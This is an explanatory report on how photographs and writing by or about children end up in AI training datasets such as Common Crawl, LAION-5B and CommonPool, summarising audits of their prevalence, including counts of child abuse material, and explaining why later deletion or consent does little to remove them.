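# Children's data in AI training corpora and the limits of consent given later

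## How a childhood record becomes training data

AI models that generate text or pictures learn from examples, and developers take a very large share of those examples from the public web. The collection on which a developer first trains a model is its training corpus. A childhood record is a photograph, text or other data made by or about a person under 18. The web holds many such records, including team photos, school newsletters, birth announcements and homework questions on forums. Software gathered them along with other web content, mostly without the child or the parents knowing. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) documented one case, in which a large training dataset included personal photos of Australian children without the knowledge or consent of the children or their families.

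Two invented people make the process easier to follow. Ana and Rui are siblings who live in the European Union. Ana, born in 2004, appears in a class photo that her school put on its website in 2012, with the pupils' names underneath. In 2018, at 14, she wrote a post on a public forum. Rui, born in 2014, appears in a photo that one of their parents put on a family blog in 2019. A dataset compiled in 2023 contains all three records, and nobody asked either sibling about it. (Real datasets tend to specialise in captioned pictures or in running text, so in practice the two would more likely turn up in separate datasets. One is simpler.)

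### From a school page to a model

Ana's class photo starts on the school's web server. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a study of a dataset called CommonPool, gives separate names to the people connected to a photo at this stage. The owner is usually whoever took the picture, the uploader put it online, and the site host runs the website. The data subject is the person the data is about, in this case Ana, and she is the only one of these people who may never have handled the file.

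If the school deletes the photo, crawlers can no longer fetch it from the school's server, but copies elsewhere remain. Hong and colleagues traced a picture of a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the person's own name. They then found the same picture on a second image-hosting site, and CommonPool included that copy, which deleting the original post would not have removed.

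School photos spread in the same way. In the first three months of 2026, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff, nearly all involving images from school websites or social media accounts. In July, the regulator urged schools to review how they share pictures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). eSafety acknowledged in its advisory that some risk remains even for a school that posts fewer images or none, since people can find pictures of its pupils elsewhere in public.

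A web crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves what each server sends back and adds any links it finds to the list, makes the next copy. The stored result is called a web crawl. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, put its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) out for public consultation in July. The guidelines note that an organisation that crawls without collection criteria may have little idea whose personal data it has gathered. The best-known series of crawls comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its archive away free. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. Suppose Common Crawl's crawler reached the school's page in 2015.

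Deletion is harder at this stage. A school can use robots.txt, a small file of instructions on its website, to tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl says it obeys such files, but they only affect future crawls. The organisation's director, Skrenta (2025), explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. On request, Common Crawl leaves the address out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools, but the 2015 archive file still contains the page.

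News publishers have had trouble getting their articles removed from Common Crawl. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a legal letter from an American trade body demanding removal, and cites an earlier report in The Atlantic that articles Common Crawl had agreed to remove were still available. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says the organisation never called removal instant or complete. If large publishers with lawyers get no further than this, a former pupil asking about one school page should not expect much. The files are also stored in more than one place, as Common Crawl has put its April 2026 archive on both Hugging Face and Amazon's storage service. People who have already taken a copy may never hear of a removal request. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-outs it receives because many of its users did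 not know about them.

An archive like this is too raw to train on, so a curator turns it into a dataset. One well-documented example is CommonPool, a dataset of images and their captions. According to Hong and colleagues, its curators took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the address of every image along with its alt-text, the short description that web pages attach to pictures for blind readers. They then downloaded 16.8 billion pictures from the original sites. After filtering out sexual and other offensive material and removing duplicates of the images used in testing, they had 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They published only a table of the image addresses, captions and some technical data, such as image size and the position of any detected face.

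The curators kept only pictures that they could still download. If the school had removed Ana's class photo in 2022, the download would have failed in 2023 and the photo would have stayed out, regardless of what the 2015 crawl contained. The exception is if another site had a copy. Deleting her forum post would not keep it out in the same way, because the archived page contains the text itself, and a curator can take it from the archive years after Ana has deleted the original.

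CommonPool users download the table and run a script that fetches each picture from the web. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads for the dataset family. That count includes smaller subsets, and one user can download many times, so it isn't a count of holders, and nobody has a list of them. Deleting the row about Ana from the table keeps it from future users of the corrected version, but not from people who already downloaded the table. If the photo is deleted from the school's website, later users get a broken link but still get the caption, with her name if the school put it there. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million rows in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, although all of them had worked two years before, and all the captions were still in the table.

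### What training does to the parameters

The developer now has a large store of pictures and text and trains a model on it. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

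In a language model, one step goes roughly like this. The program feeds in a stretch of text, the model computes a prediction of the next word or piece of a word, and the program measures how far off the prediction was. It then changes each parameter a little, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller:

new value of w = old value of w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

Here w is one parameter and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Many image generators learn by the same rule but on a different task. The program adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates the noise using the caption as a guide, and the program adjusts the parameters according to the error. The program repeats this process batch by batch, through billions of examples.

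Training on Ana's photo changes many of the model's parameters very slightly, and later pictures change the same parameters again. No parameter belongs to Ana, so the model has no separate entry for her that someone could open or delete. An image generator with one billion parameters, trained on all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool, would have nearly thirteen pictures for every parameter, so it could not store each picture separately. The model mostly retains general patterns, such as how class photos tend to look. But that is an average over the whole dataset, and some individual records leave enough of a trace that someone can reproduce or detect them, which researchers call memorisation.

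The developer now holds both a copy of the dataset and a file of the model's parameters. Erasing Ana's photo from the dataset changes what the next model learns from, but not the existing model. The EDPB accepts that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Destroying the parameter file would remove whatever information about her it contains, but only if nobody else has a copy. Some developers publish their parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after that. Developers also update models by training them further, without repeating the first and most expensive stage, so a later version can start from parameters that Ana's photo helped to set.

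The last stage is output, which usually comes from a system built around a model rather than from the model alone. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If a chatbot correctly names Ana's old school, the name may have come from the model's parameters, or the system may have just looked it up on the school's page. Deleting the page would stop the lookup but leave the parameters unchanged. An output filter could block the name in both cases, also without changing the parameters. Deleting the conversation would remove only that conversation.

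### By a child, about a child, published by someone else

Ana's forum post is data by a child, since she wrote it and chose to publish it. The class photo is data about a child, since she only posed for it. Rui's photo is also data about a child, but a parent published it. A parent ordinarily gives permission on a young child's behalf (proxy consent), so anyone who had asked for permission to use the picture in 2019 would have been asking the person who uploaded it.

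The categories can overlap. If a friend quoted Ana's post in a reply, her words also appear in something the friend published, and she can delete the post but not the reply.

These differences affect what a person could have expected. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB's guidelines treat people who made their own data public as more likely to expect others to process it. Of the siblings' three records, only the forum post could fit this rule, and it fits poorly. The guidelines also tell developers to consider whether the person is a minor, and in 2018 ChatGPT was four years from release. They further state that putting one's data on an open web page is not consent to scraping.

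The US children's privacy rule, COPPA, covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13. Hong and colleagues found children's names and faces in CommonPool but could not determine whether each item had come from a child or was only about one, and they argue that web scraping in general has the same problem. The table lists each picture's web address and caption, but not who uploaded it or whether the person in it knew.

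As one precaution, the EDPB recommends leaving out websites used mainly by minors. That might have excluded Ana's forum, if most of its members were teenagers. It would probably have missed the family blog, which is an adult's site, and quite possibly the school's page, which parents read at least as much as pupils do.

### Three ages

The question "How old was the child?" has three answers for each record, and they are easy to confuse. The ages below are the ages each sibling reaches in the relevant year.

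| Record | Age when recorded | Age when collected (2023) | Age when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's class photo, 2012 | 8 | 19 | 22 in 2026 |
| Ana's forum post, 2018 | 14 | 19 | 22 in 2026 |
| Rui's blog photo, 2019 | 5 | 9 | 12 in 2026, 18 in 2032 |

Whether something is a childhood record depends on the person's age when it was recorded, which is the only one of the three ages that a picture can show. Software that estimates age from faces would correctly count Ana's class photo as a picture of a child, even though she was an adult when the curator collected it.

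A person's age when their data is collected determines whom the curator could have asked for permission. Ana was 19 and legally able to answer for herself, so no parent's permission, given or assumed, could have replaced hers. For Rui, the curator would have had to ask a parent. Under EU law, anyone who relies on their own "legitimate interest" in using personal data must weigh it against the interests of the person concerned, in particular where that person is a child. The reference to children plainly covered Rui in 2023. It is much less clear whether it covered Ana, who was an adult but whose picture showed her at eight.

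Ana's record was also collected more than once, although the table gives a single date. The crawler copied the school's page in 2015, when Ana was 11. The curator fetched the photo in 2023, when she was 19, and a user who ran the download script in 2025 collected it again, when she was 21. The table uses 2023 because that is when somebody first selected the record for training.

A person's current age determines who can act now. Ana can already write to the school, Common Crawl or a developer in her own name about something that happened when she was eight. Rui is 12 and comes of age in 2032, nine years after the curator finished the dataset. By then the blog may be gone, and people whom neither he nor his parents could name may still have copies of the photo.

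## Photographs of children in image datasets

Nobody has counted the children in any of the large image datasets. A few studies have each examined a small part of one. Their sampling methods and definitions of a child differ, so it makes little sense to compare or add their totals. All of them measure presence, meaning whether a record is in a training corpus, regardless of what a model has retained from it.

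### Family albums on Flickr

Researchers were collecting children's photos from the web well before image generators became popular. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a collection of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos. The uploaders had all chosen Creative Commons licences, which are standard licences that let other people reuse a work. Many families kept their albums on Flickr in the 2000s, so the collection included many photos of birthday parties and beach holidays. A team at the University of Washington used it to build MegaFace, a dataset for developing face recognition, with more than four million photos of about 672,000 people.

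Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of The New York Times tracked down some of those people in 2019. One was a 19-year-old student whose mother had opened a Flickr account in 2005 and uploaded pictures of her and her brother. The student said she wished someone had asked her first. Rui, whose photo a parent published, could end up in a similar position.

A licence to use a photograph covers the copyright, which normally belongs to whoever took the picture. It gives no permission on behalf of the people pictured, so it could not replace asking the child. Few parents who chose a licence in 2005 are likely to have had face recognition in mind.

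IBM also took about a million pictures from the Yahoo collection of Flickr photos for *Diversity in Faces* (2019), a dataset meant to make face recognition work more evenly across groups of people. NBC News found photographers who did not know their pictures were in it. In the same year, Nvidia published 70,000 portraits from Flickr, some of children, for training a program that generates new faces.

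### What Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B

The datasets used to train today's image generators are far bigger. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, each containing an image's web address and caption. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it, according to Hong and colleagues.

In 2024 Hye Jung Han, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, examined a very small part of LAION-5B. She first reported 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states, and a month later 190 photos of children from every Australian state and territory. The photos show scenes ranging from births to school carnivals, and some had been online for up to a decade when LAION built the dataset.

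Some photos came with details that identified the children. In a photo from Perth, two boys aged 3 and 4 hold paintbrushes in front of a mural, and the caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch could find nothing else about the boys online. In a Brazilian photo, a two-year-old touches the fingers of her newborn sister. Nine years after the birth, Human Rights Watch reported that the caption and the data embedded in the file reveal both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

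A class photo with the pupils' names underneath would resemble other pictures in these datasets. Human Rights Watch (2024) told an Australian Senate committee that schools had uploaded some of the pictures to websites themselves, and that some don't appear on the public parts of those sites.

Another picture is a frame from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the address watch it. LAION told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that everything Human Rights Watch had found was publicly available. That is probably technically right, because the crawler didn't need a password. But the uploader was relying on strangers not having the address, and a crawler collects addresses by the billion. Privacy scholars call this protection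 "practical obscurity", and Hong and colleagues note that it disappears once somebody gathers the scattered material.

These finds do not give a reliable rate for the whole dataset, because accounts conflict on how Han picked the images she reviewed. Human Rights Watch said that it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and both Information Age and ABC News (2024) reported a sample of 5,850 images. (That is exactly 0.0001% of 5.85 billion, so the number may have been calculated from the percentage rather than counted.) The 190 Australian photos would be 3.2% of that sample. Ars Technica's *AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings* quotes Han as describing a random sample of about 5,000 photos, but LAION called the samples "handpicked". Human Rights Watch's own publications give the size of the review but not the method.

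Rough arithmetic makes a random draw from the whole dataset hard to believe. If 3.2% of LAION-5B were photos of identifiable Australian children, it would hold nearly 190 million of them, or about thirty for every child in the country. Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people. If American children were in the dataset at the same rate per head, they alone would make up around 40% of it. Han told ABC News that children seemed over-represented, which she found strange. More likely, something about her search led her to places or subjects where Australian children turn up.

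The photos can't be used to estimate how common children's photos are in the dataset, because the method used to find them is unknown. LAION objected that the amount of data was too small to draw conclusions from, but a truly random sample of 5,850 images would estimate a 3% share to within about half a percentage point, however big the dataset.

Han found pictures of children in the dataset, with names and places attached, and LAION confirmed this. She looked at very little of the dataset, so she is almost certainly right that it contained many more.

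Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* later gave higher totals, 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and confirmed that LAION had removed the photos it had been told about. The earlier figures counted photos rather than children, and one photo can show several children, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Han found more photos.

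### Counting children in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues had a better sample for CommonPool, a random 0.1% of its 12.8 billion entries, so they could scale their counts up to the whole dataset with a margin of error. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl, so a child pictured in one may well be in the other.

The team first searched the captions for "child" and related words. They found children's birth certificates and passport details, and a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Many of these images came from news articles or blogs. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that parents had agreed to the article, but that is different from agreeing to a training dataset. They don't give a count for these documents, and a search by English keywords would miss most of them,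 so this part of the audit shows only that they exist.

Hong and colleagues next searched for images from websites made for children. Under COPPA, the US children's privacy rule, industry groups can certify sites that promise to follow the rule. The sample contained 315 images from 52 certified sites. They checked all 315 by hand and found a child's face in 14 and a name in 14. Scaling up from the sample, they estimate that CommonPool has between 272,000 and 358,000 images from these sites. This range is not a count of children, since fewer than one in twenty of the images they checked showed a child's face.

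A broader category, sites that the internet company Cloudflare labels safe for kids, produced about 12,700 images, mostly of toys and cartoons. A third of the images came from a forum for radio-controlled models. Pictures of children are more likely to appear on sites such as parents' blogs, local newspapers and school websites than on sites made for children.

Some images contain a child's personal data without showing the child. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool has at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people they could find online, and some of those CVs list the birth dates of the applicant's children. Cameras can also add hidden data to photo files, such as the time and location. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location field, and when the team re-examined 5,000 of them, 28.6% had precise coordinates. If Rui's parent took the blog photo at home on a phone with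 location switched on, and the blog didn't remove the data, the file could show where he lived.

#### Six million, at the very least

The most useful figure for counting children comes from Hong and colleagues' test of how many faces CommonPool's face-detection software had missed. The dataset's curators had tried to protect people by running the software on every image. The download script blurs each detected face unless the user switches the blurring off.

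Researchers ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face where the curators' software had found none. The researchers checked each of these images and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. Forty-eight of the 854 images showed a child who was unambiguously under 13.

Hong and colleagues scale up the 854, to between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces, but they don't do the same for the children. This reference's own arithmetic is:

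48 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 6.1 million images

The estimate of six million is based on a count of only 48, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 4.5 and 8 million. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, which is too small for a clear portrait, although the team also found some sharp ones.

Six million is much too low an estimate of all the children in CommonPool. It leaves out teenagers and any younger child whose age was in doubt. Above all, it leaves out every picture in which the curators' software had detected a face, about 25,000 of the 100,000, because nobody looked for children in those. If one in a hundred of them, to take an illustrative figure, showed a child under 13, that would add another 32 million images across the dataset.

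Ana's class photo would probably not be among the six million, because the test excluded any picture in which the software detected a face, and hers shows a whole class. Rui's photo would be included only if the software missed his face. Otherwise his face is blurred, but any user can turn the blur off, and the caption still includes whatever his parent wrote under the picture.

### One picture in fourteen

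*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the share of images that show a child. It uses another dataset, CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures that Google compiled from the web, to build a test for software that detects children in images.

The team downloaded the 2.27 million pictures that were still available in September 2024. An object detector found people in 42% of them, and two team members hand-labelled 10,000 of these, chosen at random. They agreed on 9,937, of which 1,675 (16.9%) showed a child.

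Kireev and colleagues stop there, because they wanted a test set and not a census. Combining the two percentages, which is again this reference's own arithmetic, gives:

0.42 × 0.169 ≈ 0.07

About 7% of the downloaded pictures, or roughly 160,000 images, show a child. As a rough check, 5.3% of the captions contain a word such as "baby", "boy" or "girl". Captions would be expected to give a lower figure, since many don't mention a child who is in the picture. One such caption describes only athletes racing in a stadium.

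The 7% figure includes drawings, cartoons and statues of children. Kireev and colleagues counted these because platforms and courts have to apply rules about images of minors, and in some countries those rules cover fictional ones. That makes sense for a detector, but it makes the figure too high for a question about consent, since a cartoon child has no privacy to lose. There is no good way to subtract the drawings. In the CommonPool test they made up a quarter of the images that people checked by hand, but those were images on which two face detectors had disagreed, and drawings are likely to be more common among such images.

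The age labels are also judgements. The two labellers marked a picture as showing a child if they thought, from looks alone, that someone in it was more likely than not to be under 18. A young-looking 20-year-old could therefore be counted as a child, and a tall 17-year-old boy might not be. The labellers nearly always agreed, though.

The study doesn't support applying the 7% to other datasets. For CommonPool, that would give about 900 million pictures of children, but the two datasets differ too much for the estimate to be reliable. Google filtered CC3M heavily, keeping good-quality pictures whose captions matched what they showed. CommonPool is much rougher and seems to have fewer people in it. Its curators' software found a face in only a quarter of the images, though this isn't quite the same measure as the 42%, since a person seen from behind has no visible face. The captions also differ.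 Google replaced names in the CC3M captions with general words, turning "Harrison Ford" into "actor". Ana's class photo could have been in CC3M without her name, whereas CommonPool would have kept it.

Six million images are about 0.05% of CommonPool, and the share in CC3M is almost 150 times higher. Much of that gap must come from the definitions. The CommonPool figure counts only young children whose faces the software missed, while the CC3M figure counts anyone who looks under 18, real or drawn. The true share for CommonPool is certainly above 0.05%, but no published study shows how far above. A fairly small study could estimate it by labelling a few thousand random images by hand, as Kireev and colleagues did.

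### Child sexual abuse material

Some of the images in these datasets are child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, a study of LAION-5B by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected images (Fortune, 2023). A second Fortune article a day later (Fortune, 2023) gave the number as more than 1,000, counting only images that outside specialists had confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline and later released a cleaned version.

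The higher figure is about one entry in 1.8 million. Han found no new abuse images in her review for Human Rights Watch, but at that frequency she had almost no chance of finding one. Finding such rare material requires a targeted search of the whole dataset, because even a large random sample can miss it.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that had helped to confirm the Stanford results, later examined a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software that detects nudity. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025) reports nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors, or about one image in a thousand. That rate is far higher than in LAION-5B, which is less surprising given that the compilers of the nudity dataset were looking for sexual content. More than 120 of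 the 680 images show victims whom the authorities have identified or already know of. The charity searched only for material it already knew about, so there may be more.

The dataset had been available since 2019, and the charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a detector trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had relied on the detector. Many of the researchers presumably did not know what was in the collection, and some were building tools to keep harmful pictures off the internet.

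The largest figure, published in January 2026, is also the hardest to interpret. In 2025, Amazon scanned data it had gathered for training AI models and sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US center that collects such reports. Amazon says it removed the material before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in 2024.

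These reports can't be read as a count of abuse images, because Amazon deliberately set its software to accept loose matches when comparing files with a database of known images of real victims. Amazon says this produces a high percentage of false positives but hasn't said how high. Outsiders can't check either. According to NCMEC's reply, described in Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the reports didn't include the file in question or even its digital fingerprint.

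A second misunderstanding lasted for months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians thought they were about AI-made pictures because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". The reports were about possible matches to photographs of real children, found in material due to go into a model, and Pfefferkorn points out that none involved pictures made by AI.

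Amazon told NCMEC that nearly all the images were in data from outside the company, but couldn't say where they had come from. NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports. Other companies sent far fewer reports, with more detail. Google and OpenAI said they had found suspected material in their training data and reported it. Meta said it searches for such material but wouldn't say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data.

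The gap between Amazon and the rest could mean that Amazon's data was dirtier, that it scanned more data, or that its matching settings were looser. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which, such as how many files each company scanned and how many matches a person confirmed.

### What closed datasets leave unknown

Amazon's reports offer rare but limited evidence of what a commercial training corpus contains. Software that looks for known abuse images would not flag ordinary photos of children, such as Ana's class photo or Rui's picture on the blog. No AI company in these studies has published a count of the ordinary pictures of children in its training data.

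The Human Rights Watch, Stanford and CommonPool studies were possible because anyone could download the data. Human Rights Watch itself notes that datasets which companies build and own "go unexamined". LAION defended itself on similar grounds, telling Information Age that others can collect the same public pictures for datasets that mostly stay closed, whereas LAION opens its own to scrutiny. That seems fair as far as it goes, since publishing a dataset exposes an organisation to bad headlines that it would avoid by keeping quiet. Hong and colleagues worried that their audit might push developers towards more secrecy, though they add that developers were already saying little about their data.

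It is often unclear which companies use the open datasets. CommonPool's curators meant it for academic research, but the licence on its table of web addresses and captions allows commercial use. Some people who posted questions on the project's code page mentioned downloading it for a company. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any well-known commercial model had trained on it.

Companies can also use pictures that an outside crawler may never reach, including those they buy or license and those people post on social networks the companies run. Information Age reported that by 2024 Meta had trained AI systems on its Australian users' public posts. Parents' public posts often include pictures of their children, and outsiders can't tell how many of those pictures a company took. A promise to filter out children would also be hard to judge, since software for detecting them still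 misses many.

Deleting the original may also be less effective with a closed dataset. If the school takes down Ana's photo, later users of CommonPool can no longer download it from the school's website, but a company that saved its own copy in 2023 can reuse it for its next model.

When Rui turns 18 in 2032, he could search the captions of an open dataset for his name, or find someone who knows how, although a photo with no name in the caption would be much harder to find. If the dataset is closed, he can only ask the company, and he has to know which one.

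## Text by and about minors in language corpora

Text is harder to audit than pictures. Someone who labels photographs by hand can guess an age from a face, but a forum post rarely comes with a face or a date of birth. Nobody seems to have audited a large text corpus the way Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool. There are partial figures on the number of school websites, the ages that bloggers and fan fiction writers give, and the share of a corpus that consists of blogs. Combining them gives an estimate with a wide range.

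Even a small share of these corpora is a lot of text. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), developers typically train a language model on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They usually start with Common Crawl's archive.

### School websites, clubs and local news

Kimmons, Hunsaker and colleagues (2019), in *The Nationwide Landscape of K-12 School Websites in the United States*, listed 98,477 American schools and analysed the home pages of 65,899 school websites. Nobody appears to have published how many of those sites are in Common Crawl, or in C4 and FineWeb, two well-known corpora that researchers made from it, though this would be easy to find out. Common Crawl publishes an index with one row for each page it has fetched, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains how to search more than two billion rows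 from a laptop. Many British schools have addresses ending in .sch.uk, so a single query could find their pages in the index. Common Crawl has also released a tool that converts its archive files into ordinary zip files, which would help anyone who wanted to read the pages as well as count them.

Lists of the biggest sites in a corpus don't help find school text, because school sites are too small to appear on them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common site in C4, Google's patent search, supplies less than 0.05% of the corpus. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text and found about 18,500 website names with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. Most school sites would be among the 14.7 million.

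The best evidence on schools comes from student newspapers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found 2,483 American schools whose newspapers used the same website template. They downloaded 1.95 million articles directly from the newspapers' sites, so the figure shows how many articles were available to crawlers rather than how many were crawled. If Common Crawl had captured every article, they would make up only about 0.09% of a crawl the size of August 2026's.

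That is a tiny share of the crawl but a large number of pupils, since school papers also print interviews, sports reports and honour rolls. Gururangan and colleagues kept 910,000 articles that high schools had published between 2010 and 2019 for their analysis. A pupil who started high school in 2019 is about 21 now, so nearly all the student authors are adults, as Ana is. The researchers did not ask them for consent. Because the authors and subjects were minors, the team neither trained a model on the articles nor released them. A developer working from a general web crawl may not know it has such articles.

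The amount of text about minors from clubs and local newspapers is even harder to estimate. Wettig and colleagues sorted their corpus by type of page and found that news from organisations made up 3.4% of the tokens and news articles 9.0%. A swimming club's results would probably fall in the first group and a local report on a school play in the second. But both groups also include company press releases and national politics, so the percentages are at best very loose upper bounds.

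### Blogs, forums and fan fiction

Children's own writing is more likely to be on blogs and forums. In the same corpus, personal blogs were the largest of 24 types of page, with 22.9% of the tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums had 8.3%, and creative writing had 1.9%. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model trained to imitate it labelled the rest. The two models agreed on about 92% of the pages where the large one was confident, so the percentages are probably not accurate to a decimal place.

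Blogs are also prominent in other corpora. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that blogging platforms usually supply a significant part of its single-language datasets.

*The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which Schler, Koppel and colleagues described in a 2006 paper, contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people, gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. The posts total over 140 million words, or about 7,250 per person. Each blog is a separate file whose name gives the blogger's stated gender and age and, where known, industry and star sign. Of the bloggers, 8,240 were aged 13 to 17, and they are now between about 35 and 40. Anyone may still download their teenage posts for non-commercial research.

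Minors make up 43% of the bloggers in this corpus, but the corpus can't show what share of all bloggers in 2004 were minors, because the compilers chose whom to include. They took three age groups with gaps between them, leaving out everyone from 18 to 22, and matched the numbers of male and female bloggers within each group.

In *An Exploration of Observable Features Related to Blogger Age*, Burger and Henderson (2006) drew 100,000 posts at random from a month of personal blogging in the winter of 2004–05. A little over half of the 87,883 bloggers had given a full date of birth. Most were adults, but blogging began at around 14 and tapered off gradually after 18. The American bloggers had a mean age of 21.

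Fan fiction writers are probably younger than the bloggers in the Blog Authorship Corpus. On FanFiction.net, people publish stories about characters from books, films and games. For *Reviews Matter* (2018), Frens, Davis and colleagues copied the whole site in early 2017 and collected 61.5 billion words of stories, more than 400 times as much text as the blog corpus. They searched 8.5 million user profiles for ages and found 284,448, with a mean of 16.8. Of these users, 62.3% were aged 13 to 19.

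The 62.3% figure doesn't establish what share of the site's writers were children, because it includes 18- and 19-year-olds and only about 3% of profiles gave an age. Teenagers may well be more willing than adults to give their age. The stated ages also ranged from 0 to 99, so some people were joking.

Frens and colleagues also estimated how old each author was when a chapter came out. Of the 3.7 million chapters with an age estimate, authors between 15 and 20 wrote 1.6 million, or 44%. That range includes some adults and excludes authors under 15. Minors may have written between a quarter and a half of these chapters, but that is a guess. It is also unclear how much of FanFiction.net is in any training corpus.

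### Why the author's age is missing

Suppose Ana used a pseudonym for her 2018 forum post. The forum may have asked for her date of birth when she joined, but it kept that in its membership database, and the crawler saved only the public page. The post's content is also a poor guide to her age, because she could have written the same complaint about a teacher at 14 or, from memory, at 22.

Even the age stated in a blogger's profile can be misleading. Burger and Henderson noticed a small cluster of bloggers whose profiles put their age at about five, and concluded that parents had probably written or strongly encouraged the blogs. If a parent keeps a diary of a child's life under the child's birth date, the diary is data about a child, but software that relied on the profile would count it as a child's writing.

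The two researchers also tried to build software to tell whether a blogger was under 18. Their best version made only a few percent fewer errors than a program that always guessed "adult". That was twenty years ago, and current language models ought to do much better, but there is little material to train or test them on. *TextAge* (2024) cites the lack of text from younger people as an obstacle to detecting underage writers. *KidLM* (2024) describes a corpus of writing for children, and occasionally by them, that began with a Google search for suitable websites because no general corpus labels such text.

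Even a good detector would wrongly flag many adults' posts if minors are rare. If minors wrote 5 of every 100 posts and the software were right 90% of the time for both minors and adults, it would flag an average of 4.5 posts by minors and 9.5 by adults, so about two-thirds of the flagged posts would be by adults. A researcher who knew the error rates could correct for them and recover the 5% figure, but the correction wouldn't help a developer remove children's posts, because it doesn't identify which posts are theirs.

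### What the filters remove

Before training, developers throw away most of what a crawler has collected. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens, and simple rules and the removal of duplicates brought that down to 200 billion. They then compared two quality filters, programs that score each page so that a developer can keep the best. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. The filters produced very different mixtures:

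| Type of page | Before quality filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News from organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The percentages are shares of the text left after filtering, and the team kept only about 15% of the original text in these experiments. This means DCLM-fasttext kept roughly 43% of the creative writing but less than 3% of organisations' news. A teenager's short story would therefore have been far more likely to be kept than a school newsletter, if both were typical of their type. With FineWeb-Edu, the two would have been about equally likely to be kept.

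Gururangan and colleagues tested school newspaper articles on their own copy of the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The filter was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. It gave the school articles lower scores than professional news, and school announcements scored especially low. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban areas scored higher, although each effect was modest.

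Ana's forum post, if it was short and about herself, would probably have scored poorly. So a filter of this kind may keep many children's pages out of a corpus, but only by accident, because it doesn't take age or permission into account. A polished article by a 16-year-old about an election has a good chance of passing.

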